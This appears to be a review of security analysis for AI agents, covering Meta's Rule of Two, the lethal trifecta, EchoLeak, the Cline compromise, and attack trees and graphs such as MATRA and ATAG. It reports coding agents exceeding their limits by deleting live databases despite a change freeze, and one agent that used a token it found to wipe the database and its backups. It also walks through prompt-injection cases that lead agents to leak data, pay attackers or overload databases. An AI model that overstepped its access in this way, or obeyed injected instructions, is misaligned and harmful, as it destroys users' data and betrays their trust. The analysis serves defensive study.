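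Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied in a comment that Willison quotes that the data-access property covers every sensitive system, not only private data. An agent without this property may write and communicate freely, but only with systems that don't matter to its user's security, as in a tight sandbox. Meta also changed the diagram, which now labels the pairs "lower risk" and only the centre "danger".

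Whether the Rule of Two covers an attack can depend on Ayzenberg's definition, as an example from the security vendor Blue41 shows. An insurer's agent reads claim documents and can approve payouts. An attacker files a claim with hidden instructions to pay €4,800 into the attacker's account, and the agent does so. The agent has leaked nothing, so the trifecta doesn't cover the case. Under Ayzenberg's definition, the payment system counts as sensitive, so the agent has all three of Meta's properties and needs supervision.

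The reply works as a defense of the rule here, but only because it counts one tool twice. The payment tool provides both access to a sensitive system and the power to change state, and the two can't be separated. If an analyst counts tools and inputs instead of Meta's properties, the minimal unsafe set for a fraudulent payout has two members, untrusted input and the payment tool. A developer who counts that way and remembers only that the rule allows two will approve a dangerous agent.

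Someone also has to decide which systems matter and whose losses count. Ayzenberg refers to security outcomes for the agent's user. But the browsing research agent can fill in forms on any website, so a hostile page could presumably make it send junk or false reports to other people's sites without harming its own user. Meta lists spam among the problems its rule doesn't address.

The other pairs can do harm too. An agent with untrusted input and data access but no outbound action can give its user a false answer. Meta classes misinformation in a response as a lower-consequence outcome, but how serious it is depends on what the user does next. A wrong account number in an invoice summary is serious if the user sends a payment to it. In another of Blue41's examples, hidden text makes the insurance agent look up every earlier claim one at a time and retry every failed lookup. This runs up a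 large bill, and the lookup service then limits further requests, which blocks legitimate claims.

An agent with data access and outbound action can cause harm without an attacker. Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov (2026), in *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*, cite a coding agent that deleted a production database despite an explicit freeze on changes.

Each permitted pair can therefore cause some harm, so it is fair to call the pairs "lower risk" but not "safe". Meta already concedes much of this by excluding agent mistakes and minor consequences of injection from what the rule covers. It also calls the rule a supplement to older principles such as least privilege (giving a program only the access it needs). A narrower claim than the slogan still holds, which is that an attacker who injects instructions can do the most serious damage to an agent's own user when the agent has all three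 properties, provided that the analyst counts every system worth attacking as sensitive.

### EchoLeak: an outbound path nobody listed

An analyst may not know which capabilities an agent has. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) examines a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. Researchers at Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it in May, and the details became public in June. An attacker only had to send an employee an email. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot could retrieve the email, follow its hidden instructions and leak confidential information, without the employee clicking on anything.

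Copilot clearly had two of the capabilities, since it took in email from outside the company and could read the messages and files its user could read. Outbound action was harder to spot because Copilot couldn't send email. But the software that displayed its answers could contact outside servers, and the content of an answer could trigger that contact. Someone listing only Copilot's own tools could have missed this path and counted only two of Meta's properties. Willison's definition fits the case better because it includes any way of requesting a web address.

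Microsoft's assistant had a classifier to catch injected instructions, a filter for links in answers and a list of permitted sites, but the attack got past all three. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft gave the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. EchoLeak shows that the combination was sufficient for theft in a major product, though Microsoft reported no known exploitation against customers.

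The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when connected to a Gmail account. The request carrying the stolen data came from the AI service, not the user's computer, so an employer monitoring its own machines might have seen nothing. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and again there was no evidence of a campaign against real victims.

### Cline: a secret in the next room

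Someone exploited the weakness at Cline, which makes a coding agent. The company used a separate agent to sort the bug reports, or issues, on its GitHub page. This agent ran whenever any user opened an issue (Willison, 2026, *Clinejection*), and it could run commands and read and write files. The security researcher Adnan Khan found that an issue's title was enough to take control of the agent.

The sorting agent read untrusted input, could execute code and could take outbound action through its commands. A nightly release process, not the agent, held the secret token for publishing new versions of Cline. According to Willison, the attack reached that token indirectly, by altering something the release process later loaded. He writes that Cline didn't act promptly on Khan's report and that an anonymous attacker took advantage.

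On 17 February 2026, the attacker published a version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw, an unrelated open-source agent. The compromised version stayed available for roughly eight hours, according to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*. Plushcap's *Post-mortem* reports that Cline's code editor extensions were unaffected. Cline said the release had delivered no malicious code, but skybrian (2026), in *Postmortem*, doubts that installing OpenClaw on people's computers was benign.

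The sorting agent could change something that a more privileged process trusted. An analyst who looked at the agent alone might have missed this and found only untrusted input and the power to change state, with no sensitive access. Willison had objected to that pair three months earlier. Ayzenberg's definition of a sensitive system covers this case, but the analyst can apply it only after working out what every other process reads. Meta also counts properties within one session, but this attack passed from one automated job to another.

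Cline is unusual because it was a confirmed attack that used prompt injection. Neelou and colleagues report that most confirmed incidents involving agents come from compromised packages, marketplaces and connectors, while researchers have mostly demonstrated injection attacks in the laboratory. They advise against concluding from this that injection can be ignored.

### How common is the full combination?

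The answer depends on whether one counts tools or agents. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to outside services. Developers publish tools in bundles called servers, and a user can connect several servers to one agent. Willison worries that MCP encourages people to mix tools from different sources, because no single vendor can protect them from the resulting combinations.

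*Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) checked 12,230 tools on 1,360 public servers for the trifecta's three capabilities. It confirmed at least one capability in 1,062 tools (8.7%) and on 370 servers (27.2%). Nearly all of these tools had only one.

| Confirmed capabilities | Tools |
|---|---|
| Untrusted input only | 472 |
| Data access only | 391 |
| Outbound communication only | 180 |
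| Two of the three | 17 |
| All three | 2 |

Someone reviewing these tools individually would almost never see the full combination. There are 472 × 391 × 180, or about 33 million, ways to assemble it by choosing one tool from each of the first three rows. Most of these trios would never end up in the same agent, but there are far too many to check by hand.

The 8.7% figure is probably too low. The researchers used tool descriptions to identify 5,666 potentially risky tools, then tested whether each one worked in a real agent. About 30% of servers required accounts the researchers couldn't easily get, and others needed complicated software or failed to run. Some of the tools they couldn't confirm presumably work for people who have the right accounts.

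Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the combination was enough for an attack. They assembled ten trios from popular tools, connected them to the coding application Cursor and set it to act without asking for approval. Nine trios leaked private data at least once in ten attempts, and 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded. The trio that never leaked data combined tools for web pages and work plans with one for naming folders in a music collection. The researchers think the model tended not to combine such unrelated functions, but a better-written attack might still succeed.

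The choice of model made a larger difference. In tests of the same trio of capabilities across five applications and three styles of injected prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked data in 53 of 75 attempts, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The combination alone therefore doesn't determine how likely an attack is to succeed, though all of these models are now old.

Finished agents come with many tools and usually have the full combination. Neelou and colleagues found it in 98 of the 100 agents they chose to represent ten product classes. The exceptions were one general assistant and one data-engineering agent.

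This figure is less reliable than it looks. Neelou and colleagues define the last part of the trifecta as outbound action in one place and as the ability to execute tools in another, while Adversa AI's *The AI risk quadrant for agents* defines it as the ability to communicate externally. An agent that can only run calculations offline would meet the tool-execution definition but not the other two. Neelou and colleagues also attribute the lower risk of simple conversational agents to the lack of part of the trifecta, which is hard to reconcile with their finding the trifecta in every conversational agent they assessed. All three authors work at Adversa AI, a security vendor, as its *Authors & Contributors* page shows, though the company presents the project as vendor-neutral.

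Even if the true share is only 80%, too many agents have the trifecta for a buyer to use it to choose between them. Neelou and colleagues recommend asking whether the agent executes tools and whether it does so in a sandbox. They calculate that tool execution alone explains 76% of the variation in how much damage a compromised agent could do. They assigned the damage scores using their own rules, so the result isn't evidence about actual losses. It does suggest that leaving code execution off both lists weakens them, because they don't distinguish an agent with a command line on its owner's computer from one that can only send email.

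### Can supervision make all three acceptable?

If nearly every agent has all three properties, nearly every agent needs the supervision that Meta requires in such cases. But people are poor supervisors. In an Anthropic study that Willison reports, 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent that asked permission for its actions. Partway through, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Many users have switched such requests off altogether. Zhao and colleagues cite figures showing that about 20% of new users, and more than 40% of experienced ones, let their agents approve everything automatically.

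Meta also accepts "another reliable means of validation", and the "auto mode" in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, is now a candidate. Auto mode checks actions automatically, and Anthropic calculated that it would have blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study. Trajectory Labs, a testing firm commissioned by Anthropic, then tried 72 injection scenarios against three Claude models in auto mode, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. An Anthropic employee suggested that the company should have titled its announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta".

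This is the best evidence so far that an agent can have all three capabilities and still be reasonably safe, but it doesn't prove that the combination is no longer enough for an attack. If an attack worked one time in 500 and the attempts were independent, 720 attempts would still have about a 24% chance of producing no successes. The result also covers only one application. On PromptArmor's office tasks, 10% of attacks succeeded against Opus 5, one of the three models in the auto mode test. Willison wants more independent confirmation and doubts that any version of auto mode could stop an agent from installing a malicious package that looks like a routine part of its task. He is still looking for practical ways to run agents without any data or tools that could cause harm in the wrong hands.

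## What have attack trees of agent systems found?

A three-item rule counts outbound action as a single item, whether an agent can only answer email or also has a browser and a command line. An attack tree of a particular deployment is more specific, because its leaves are the routes that deployment offers. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) uses attack trees to analyse a personal assistant that helps a developer run a small business. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) uses them to analyse a healthcare assistant for patients and clinicians.

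Both studies found dangerous combinations that the lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two miss. Their risk scores are much less trustworthy, because they depend on the researchers' judgement and because one of the rules for combining them can lower a score even when the attacker's easiest route is still open.

### The developer's assistant

Van hamme and colleagues demonstrate MATRA, a general method, on OpenClaw, the open-source agent that the Cline attacker installed on other people's computers. Their example uses OpenClaw's real tools and default settings, with an invented developer who runs an online booking platform and instructs the agent through the chat app Telegram. The agent can run commands, edit files, browse the web, save memories and answer customers' emails. It also queries the platform's live database from its command line, so it has all four of the main capabilities.

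The method has four stages.

1. In the system analysis, the analyst maps how data flows between programs, stores and outsiders, and lists the assets that need protection.
2. In the impact assessment, the system's owner rates how bad it would be if each asset leaked, changed without permission or stopped working. The worst outcomes become the roots of the trees.
3. To construct a tree, the analyst splits the root into objectives that must all succeed, then lists the techniques for each objective and the specific routes for each technique. Public catalogues of attacks on language models supply many of the techniques.
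4. In the risk quantification, the analyst rates each route and combines the ratings into a score from 1 to 9.

For the booking platform, the first stage lists seven assets: login credentials, messaging accounts, workspace files, the agent's memory, the agent software, the database and the platform's users. The users count as an asset because an attacker could trick them with messages from the developer's accounts. The second stage lists nine harms.

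| Asset | Harm at the root of the tree | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Keys for outside services leak | High |
| Messaging accounts | The agent sends unauthorised messages to customers or contacts | High |
| Workspace files | Source code or secrets leak | High |
| Memory | An attacker plants content in the agent's long-term memory | Moderate |
| Database | Heavy queries disrupt bookings and payments | High |
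| Database | Customers' personal data and booking records leak | High |
| Agent software | A changed setting weakens the security controls | High |
| Database | Booking or invoice records become corrupted | High |
| Users | Messages from the agent trick customers into giving up their credentials | High |

Only three of the nine are thefts of data the agent can reach, the one harm the trifecta covers. The list still reflects only the owner's point of view, because the owner rates the damage to the business, so harm to strangers appears at a root only if the owner cares about it.

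### The scoring rule

The analyst rates the likelihood of each route as low, moderate or high, based on two judgements. One is whether the attacker has the skill that the route demands. The other is how likely the route is to work against the existing controls. An objective then gets the highest rating among its alternative routes, because an attacker will choose the easiest. The whole attack gets the lowest rating among its objectives, because all of them must succeed:

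Likelihood = lowest, across the objectives, of (highest, across the routes to that objective)

Risk = Likelihood × Impact

Low counts as 1, moderate as 2 and high as 3, so the worst possible score is 9.

This calculation works from the bottom up, like the one for the cheapest way into the safe, but a leaf shared between branches can't make the answer wrong, because the rule uses only maximums and minimums.

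The result isn't a probability, though. If three independent routes each work 30% of the time, an attacker who tries all three succeeds about 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³), but the rule uses only one of them. Van hamme and colleagues concede that the rule may underestimate the risk when several moderate routes interact, and they recommend also counting the feasible routes.

Taking the minimum has the opposite bias. If two independent steps each work half the time, both will work only a quarter of the time, but the minimum is still a half. The minimum is a sensible choice for prompt injection because the steps are far from independent, as in the Email-Bot attack.

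### Stealing the customer records

Van hamme and colleagues work through one data theft in detail. A malicious customer sends a support email with instructions hidden in an attachment. The agent reads the email, looks up other customers' records and sends them to the attacker. The attack has two objectives, manipulating the model and getting the data out.

| Configuration | Manipulating the model | Getting the data out | Risk |
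|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | High | High | 9 |
| Commands run in a container with no network | High | High | 9 |
| The same container, a list of permitted email recipients, and sanitised replies | High | Low | 3 |

The container, a kind of sandbox, doesn't lower the score. It stops the agent's commands from contacting an outside server, but the agent can still send email because the email tool runs in OpenClaw's gateway, the program that connects the agent to its messaging accounts. OpenClaw's documentation page *Sandboxing* confirms that the gateway stays outside the container and that sandboxing is off by default. The agent's Telegram reply can also include an image whose web address carries the stolen data. Telegram fetches the image automatically, much as Microsoft's software contacted outside servers in the EchoLeak attack.

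The study identifies four ways to send data out: a network command, an email, an image address and a link that the developer would have to click. Each forms a minimal attack set with the malicious email, and the container blocks only one of the four. Outbound communication is a single item in the trifecta, but to remove it here, a defender has to close every channel.

The permitted-recipient list and the sanitised replies deal with the other three. The list stops the agent from writing to strangers, and the sanitiser removes or rewrites web addresses that contain encoded data. The rating for manipulating the model stays high throughout, because the agent has to read whatever customers send.

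The final score of 3 may be too low. According to Van hamme and colleagues, the agent's browser also runs outside the container, and neither of the added controls clearly restricts it. It could therefore leak customer data through a web address, the route that Meta closed off for its travel assistant. If that route is as easy as email, the risk goes back to 9.

The tree also has no separate objective for data access, which the harm at the root implies. This makes it easy to overlook the option of keeping customers' personal details away from the agent. A container with no network would normally cut the agent off from the database too, unless the developer gave it another connection. The researchers assume the database stays reachable because the agent's database work depends on it. A developer who could do without that work could remove the agent's access to the database, which would be a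 more dependable defence than a filter on replies.

### An outage and a mistake

Two of the other harms involve the same database but need different controls. In the first, a competitor plants an instruction in a web page that the developer asks the agent to research. The agent then runs a query that pairs every booking with every other booking, which makes 10 billion pairs if there are 100,000 bookings. The query ties up the database and stops bookings and payments for everyone. The risk is 9 by default. It falls to 3 if the database limits how long a query can run and how many connections it accepts, and if the system rejects queries estimated to need a lot of computing resources.

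This attack steals nothing and alters no records. An agent that takes in untrusted input and can only read the database could carry it out. The Rule of Two permits that pair, unless Meta would count overloading a server as changing its state. The case is therefore a more serious challenge to the rule than a false answer or a large bill, although it is a constructed example, not a reported attack.

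The second harm doesn't require an attacker. The developer asks the agent to cancel all unpaid bookings more than 90 days old. The agent leaves "unpaid" out of its database command, so it cancels every old booking. Customers receive cancellation notices, the payment program attempts refunds and the revenue reports are wrong. Van hamme and colleagues rate the chance of this error as moderate and its impact as high, which gives a risk of 6. Limiting the agent to a read-only database account reduces the risk to 3.

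As with the email to the wrong Mike, the agent can make this error with only data access and outbound action, without untrusted input. The read-only account prevents the error, but it also stops the agent from doing what the developer asked. The alternative in the study is to hold each change until a person confirms it, but that person would have to notice one missing condition. The Anthropic study of permission requests gives little reason to expect that they would.

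The score of 6 depends on two debatable choices.

- The study's own ratings put accidental corruption of the database at moderate impact. The method uses the highest rating from any source, so the accident gets the rating for a deliberate attack. With a moderate impact, the score would be 2 × 2 = 4.
- The study doesn't let the likelihood of an accident exceed the chance that the model makes the error in the first place. The table it uses for attackers has no such limit and would combine the same ratings into a high likelihood. The score would then be 3 × 3 = 9.

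So the risk from the same mistake could be 4 or 9. That gap is larger than the improvement from the read-only account.

The scale also cannot give a high-impact attack a score below 3, because low likelihood counts as 1 and high impact as 3. The researchers say that the read-only account eliminates one of the two objectives entirely, but that objective still scores 3, the same as the theft after filtering. A list of minimal attack sets would distinguish these cases, because the read-only account removes a leaf from the tree, while a filter leaves the leaf in place for an attacker who finds a way past the filter.

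### Real harm without an attacker

Mistakes like the cancelled bookings are well documented. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which holds 487 records, separates harm that someone suffered from attacks that researchers only demonstrated. It classes EchoLeak as demonstrated and a July 2025 case on the Replit platform as realised harm. In that case, a coding agent deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones, improving its recovery tools and starting work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. Separating the databases matters most for a cut-set analysis, because it puts the live database out of the agent's reach instead of telling the agent to leave it alone.

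*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) describes two later cases. In February 2026, an agent moving the infrastructure of DataTalks.Club relied on an outdated record of what was running and deleted the live database along with its automatic backups. Amazon's support staff restored the data a day later from an internal copy. In April, an agent at PocketOS ran into a login problem during a test task, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the live database and the backups stored with it. The hosting provider recovered the data from its own backups and changed its software to delay deletions. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's incident summary, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

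The PocketOS agent gained the power to delete the database by reading a file that contained a token. An analyst who listed only the tools that the developers meant it to have would have missed this capability. MATRA's read-only account would not have prevented either deletion, because both agents acted through the service that hosted the database, where a restriction inside the database doesn't apply. In both cases, the data survived because someone held a copy that the agent couldn't reach.

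Data loss is also common in broader collections of failures. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) examined 547 failures of coding agents and found data loss in 31.1% of them and a security breach in 18.5%. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 207 reports of accidents and attacks, and the agent deleted files in 39% of them. Of the reports that made clear whether the user could recover the data, 40% involved at least some permanent loss. Both studies start from reported problems, so neither measures how often agents make such mistakes. Their findings are still good reason to include roots that don't require an attacker.

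### A graph built from reported attacks

MITRE (2026), an American non-profit that maintains a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, also studied OpenClaw, but started from four cases that security researchers reported in January and February 2026. It built an attack graph from these cases, gave priority to techniques that recur in it, and marked whether each technique has caused real harm or only appeared in a demonstration. The analysis is therefore based on what people have actually done to OpenClaw. But four cases are very few, and researchers looking for new flaws may not choose the same methods as criminals.

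One of MITRE's cases shows a problem with giving each harm a separate tree. A researcher found that if a user clicked a malicious link, an attacker could change OpenClaw's settings. The attacker could turn off confirmation requests, escape the sandbox and run commands directly on the user's computer.

MATRA has a root for weakened security controls, but Van hamme and colleagues treat the container and the other controls as fixed when they score the theft of customer records. An attacker who first weakens the security controls could undo the ones that give the theft tree its score of 3. The analysis would show this only if both harms appeared in one tree.

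### The healthcare assistant

Nagaraja and Bahsi analyse a typical design instead of a particular product. In this design, patients and clinicians type questions into a web application. An orchestrator acts as the agent. It plans the work, calls outside services such as translators and medical databases, and passes material to a language model. The system can also read patients' health records.

The three roots are interfering with medical procedures, leaking health records and disrupting access to them. All three are attackers' goals, so the trees leave out wrong diagnoses that the model makes without being attacked, though these could harm a patient just as badly.

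The trees cover much more than prompt injection. In one route to leaked records, a fault shows one user an answer stored for another. In a different route, an attacker recovers patient data that the model memorised during training. Neither route depends on the agent's tools, so restricting which tools an agent may combine wouldn't block them. Other branches cover stolen logins, intercepted web traffic and tampering with the model. A hospital needs to consider all of these attacks, and the trees may still leave out others.

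These are attack–defence trees, and in this study a defence makes a step harder instead of removing it. On every path, the attacker first gains a foothold, such as a clinician's stolen login, and then carries out the attack.

### Thirteen scores of 7.5

To score each step, Nagaraja and Bahsi adapt the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, an industry standard for rating software flaws. They match the step to a published flaw that resembles it and borrow that flaw's ratings. The formula for how easy a step is to exploit is

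E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U

where V depends on how close the attacker must get to the system, C on the complexity of the attack, P on the privileges it requires and U on whether a user has to help. The easiest kind of attack works over a network, is simple and needs neither privileges nor help:

E = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

No step can score higher. As in MATRA, a step with alternatives takes the highest of their scores, and a step with joint requirements takes the lowest. Of the five ways to gain a foothold for prompt injection, taking over a user's device scores 3.89 and the others score between 2.07 and 2.84, so the foothold stage scores 3.89. The injection stage also scores 3.89, so the whole path does too.

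The score accounts for the severity of the outcome only at the root of the tree. Each goal has an impact of 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60. Adding 3.89 and rounding up to one decimal place gives a score of 7.5 out of 10.

The study reports 15 branches across the three goals, and 13 of them score 7.5. The exceptions are intercepting web traffic (5.9) and flooding the model with prompts (6.5). Ties are almost inevitable because a branch gets the maximum score if it has at least one top-rated option at each stage. The researchers say that the scores are mainly useful for ranking and for comparing defences, and that the trees show how branches with equal scores differ. That is a reasonable defence of the trees, but a hospital can't use the scores to decide which of the 13 branches to fix first.

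Giving all three goals the same impact is also a problem because it treats a manipulated diagnosis as no worse than an outage. A companion study by Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*, uses a finer scale, multiplying a likelihood from 1 to 5 by an impact from 1 to 5. Misdiagnosis of a critical illness scores 4 × 5 = 20, a corrupted medication recommendation 16, an unauthorised procedure 12, and confusion between two patients' information 9. That order seems plausible, but the two researchers assigned the numbers themselves and left review by medical and security experts to future work.

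The borrowed ratings still depend on judgement, because someone must decide which published flaw resembles each step, though they look more objective than a scale of 1 to 5. Some attacks on language models have no close match, so the researchers adapt ratings by analogy. MATRA also depends on expert judgement, which is partly why Van hamme and colleagues chose a coarse scale. They suggest calibrating it with data from simulated attacks or real operations. A fixed rating for prompt injection is especially hard to defend because measured success varies so much with the model and the number of attempts.

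### What the defences buy

Nagaraja and Bahsi compare four packages of defences against prompt injection. They rate the cost of each defence from 1 to 4, based on the engineering work, equipment, upkeep and inconvenience it involves.

| Defences | Foothold | Injection | Whole path | Score out of 10 | Cost level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 | – |
| Protect users' devices | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 | 6.5 | 3 |
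| Protect all five entry routes | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–3 |
| Clean and separate the model's inputs | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 5.9 | 1–3 |
| Protect all five entry routes and require human approval | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 |

Protecting users' devices helps only a little, because the attacker can switch to another way in. Human approval doesn't improve the score once all five entry routes are protected, because gaining a foothold is by then the harder stage of the attack. The researchers present this as a way to avoid adding two protections for the same reduction in risk, though they still value approval as a last safeguard.

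The table makes the costs look easier to compare than they are. A range such as 2–3 gives the lowest and highest cost levels among the controls in a package, not their total. Protecting users' devices takes one control at level 3. Protecting all five entry routes takes that control and five others, yet its range of 2–3 makes it look no more expensive. As with blocking sets, a defender needs the total cost of each package.

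The same method leads to a different strategy for attacks on the orchestrator. Restricting which tasks it may run, checking their order and verifying the data passed between them reduces the score from 7.5 to 5.3. Protecting every entry route as well doesn't reduce the score further.

A more serious problem is that the injection tree requires one of five footholds before any injection: a stolen login, a compromised device, a malicious user, a stolen access key or intercepted traffic. An attacker who plants text in an outside medical database needs none of them, just as Email-Bot's attacker only had to send an email. One example in the companion study gives a different precondition for this kind of injection, which is that the system uses outside sources without sanitising them.

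Stronger logins and better-protected devices wouldn't stop that attacker. If indirect injection had its own branch and kept its rating of 3.89, protecting all five entry routes would leave the risk at 7.5 instead of lowering it to 5.3. The table's arithmetic is correct, but one misplaced AND gate makes the package look more effective than it is.

### The majority rule

Nagaraja and Bahsi also assume that the way an attacker gets in affects how hard the next stage will be. For example, a stolen login may provide steady access, while a foothold that depends on rare timing may make everything afterwards harder. They label each entry route as low or high in complexity, then rate the attack stage as low if most routes are low and as high otherwise, including when there is a tie.

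In their own example, the attacker has two easy entry routes, and the defender makes one of them harder. The vote is now tied, so the attack stage changes from low to high complexity, and its score under the standard formula falls from 2.84 to 1.62. The path's score falls with it, provided that the untouched route is at least as easy as the original attack stage. But the attacker can still use that route and face the same attack stage as before, so the path's score should have stayed at 2.84.

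The tie-break picks the higher complexity, which gives a lower risk score, so it favours the more optimistic answer even though the paper calls it "conservative". Taking the maximum assumes that attackers pick the easiest route. A majority vote contradicts that assumption, though it would make sense if attackers picked their routes at random.

The rule can even make a system look more dangerous when a defender closes a route. In another example from the paper, the attacker has one easy entry route, scored at 2.8, and one hard route. Because of the tie, the attack stage is rated highly complex, and the path scores 2.1. If the defender closed the hard route completely, only the easy one would count, so the stage would be rated simple and the path's score would rise to 2.8. In a coherent tree, removing one of the attacker's options can never make an attack easier.

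The flaw doesn't change the final score for any of the study's eight treated scenarios, four for prompt injection and four for the orchestrator. Where the vote does switch to high, the foothold stage already has the lower score, which determines the result. It would affect a less thorough package of controls. Suppose a hospital shortened login sessions and installed software to detect attacks on users' devices, both rated at cost level 2 in the study. Three of the five entry routes would then count as highly complex, and the score would be 5.9. But a malicious user with a valid account would face no new obstacle at either stage, and that route alone scores 6.5.

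## Can a computer derive the unsafe combinations from rules?

Analysts drew the trees for the booking platform and the healthcare assistant by hand, and one misplaced AND gate made a package of hospital defences look better than it was. A program could build the diagram instead. The analyst would write general rules about how an attacker moves from one position to the next and list the facts of a particular deployment, and the program would work out every attack that follows from them. Network security engineers have worked this way since 2005, and researchers have recently tried it on agents.

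Such programs quickly and correctly derive what follows from their rules. But the published rules for agents cover only a few attacks that researchers already knew about, and some mathematical claims about the approach are wrong.

### Attack graphs for networks

*MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) introduced a program of the same name that looks for possible attacks on an organisation's network. It takes facts and rules as input. A scanner on each machine supplies facts about the programs that run there and their known flaws. Other facts record which machines the firewalls allow to communicate, who has an account where, and who may read or change which data.

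A rule gives the conditions for some result. According to one of them, an attacker can run code on a machine if all of these are true:

- A program on the machine has a flaw that a remote attacker can exploit.
- Exploiting the flaw gives the attacker the program's privileges.
- The program accepts network connections on a particular port.
- The attacker can reach that port.

Ou and colleagues wrote the rules in Datalog, a simple logic language for querying databases. "Machine" and "program" are variables in this rule, so it covers every server on the network. The conditions of a rule work like the branches of an AND gate, and several rules with the same result work like the branches of an OR gate.

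MulVAL applies the rules to the facts, adds each result to the list of facts, and repeats this until nothing new appears. It then compares what an attacker can reach with what the organisation's policy allows. *Finding Software Supply Chain Attack Paths with Logical Attack Graphs* (2025) explains that the program can also show which facts and rules led to each compromise. This record, called a logical attack graph, resembles an attack tree, except that one result can feed into several later steps.

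In one of the researchers' examples, the firewall lets internet traffic reach only a web server. The web server can contact a file server, which stores programs that staff run on their workstations. Each server has a serious flaw. MulVAL found that an attacker could take over the web server, use it to take over the file server, and alter the stored programs. When someone ran an altered program, the attacker would gain access to that person's workstation and the confidential project plan on it.

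Neither flaw alone lets the attacker reach the plan. The attacker can't contact the file server from the internet, and the web server has no direct route to the workstations. The last step exploits ordinary file sharing, so it doesn't need a flaw. A scanner that rated each flaw separately would miss the combination.

Ou and colleagues also ran MulVAL on a real network with 700 users. The workstations had four known flaws, but only one allowed a violation of the security policy, and the administrators patched it. The other three were useful only to someone who already had access to a workstation, and the administrators trusted everyone who did. Fixing those three would have meant rebooting machines that normally ran for months. Leaving those flaws unpatched was reasonable as long as nobody stole a trusted user's login.

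MulVAL analyzed a simulated network of 2,000 machines in 15.8 seconds on a 2005 desktop computer. It is this fast because it assumes that gaining a privilege never makes another attack harder, which is the coherence assumption from attack trees. The program can therefore derive each fact once and keep it, without trying the steps in every possible order.

MulVAL can only find attacks that its rules describe. *A Survey of MulVAL Extensions and Their Attack Scenarios Coverage* (2022) found 38 papers that extended the program, but the combined rules covered less than a quarter of the techniques in ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on computer systems. The survey concluded that MulVAL wasn't yet a reliable tool for assessing risk. Experts have traditionally written the rules by hand, but *An Automated Framework for Extracting Reachable Attack Chains from Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2026) tries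 to extract them from reports of attacks.

### ATAG: attack graphs for agents

*ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) adapts MulVAL to agents by adding facts and rules for applications in which several agents work together. Three of the survey's four authors went on to work on it.

| Part of the application | What the facts record |
|---|---|
| Input and output | Which agent receives the user's request and which produces the final answer or action |
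| Tools | Which tools each agent has |
| Communication | Which agents pass data to each other, directly or through shared storage |
| Outside contact | Which agents exchange data with websites, mail servers or other services |
| Weaknesses | Which model each agent runs on, and which attacks work on that model |
| Filters | Which agents lack protections such as input sanitisation (cleaning hostile content out of the input) |

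The facts about weaknesses come from a database the researchers started because no standard catalogue linked attacks to particular language models. It began with 44 records on 37 model versions, drawn from three papers and the researchers' own tests. Where possible, each record includes the attack's success rate. Developers replace models often, so the database will stay useful only if someone keeps testing new ones.

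Gandhi and colleagues tried ATAG on two applications, both running on GPT-4o-mini. The first plans trips. One agent reads the user's request, a second researches the destination online and a third writes the itinerary. An attacker adds a line to the request, recommending a malicious website. The research agent visits the site, where hidden text presents a dangerous location as an excellent bar, and the third agent includes that location in the itinerary.

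ATAG derives the attack with three rules:

1. The first agent is vulnerable to prompt injection if it receives the user's request, its model is known to follow planted links and it has no input filter.
2. An attacker can misuse the research agent if the agent before it is vulnerable to prompt injection, its own model has a suitable weakness and it can reach the internet.
3. The itinerary agent can give false information if an attacker can misuse the agent before it, its model accepts planted content and it produces the final answer.

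The resulting graph contains 12 facts and only one route to the harm, so the 12 facts form a single minimal attack set. Most describe things the application needs to work, such as internet access for the research agent. The missing filter on the first agent is the easiest to change, and adding one removes the attack from the graph. But in ATAG, a filter is either absent or completely effective. EchoLeak's hidden instructions got past Microsoft's classifier, so a real filter might only make the attack less likely.

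### Rules that fit one attack too closely

The second application answers email. An orchestrator takes the user's request and assigns work to four other agents, which fetch messages, sort them into categories, rank their urgency and send replies. In the first email, the attacker pressures the sorting agent into revealing its instructions, which then appear in the reply. A second email makes the drafting agent search the mailbox for confidential messages and send extracts to the attacker.

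Gandhi and colleagues wrote ATAG's rules to describe the attacks they demonstrated. They say that ATAG captured every one and regard this as validation, but the way the rules were written almost guaranteed that result. The rules in the original MulVAL describe general attack methods, so a newly discovered flaw usually requires only a new fact. Because ATAG's rules name particular attack procedures, a different attack would often need new rules, and somebody would have to think of that attack before writing them.

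The email rules also include conditions that an attacker doesn't need. The rule for leaking private mail requires the drafting agent to also be vulnerable to leaking instructions. The attacker in the demonstration did obtain the instructions first, but Email-Bot's attacker didn't need to. If a developer fixed only the instruction leak, ATAG would wrongly classify the mailbox as safe.

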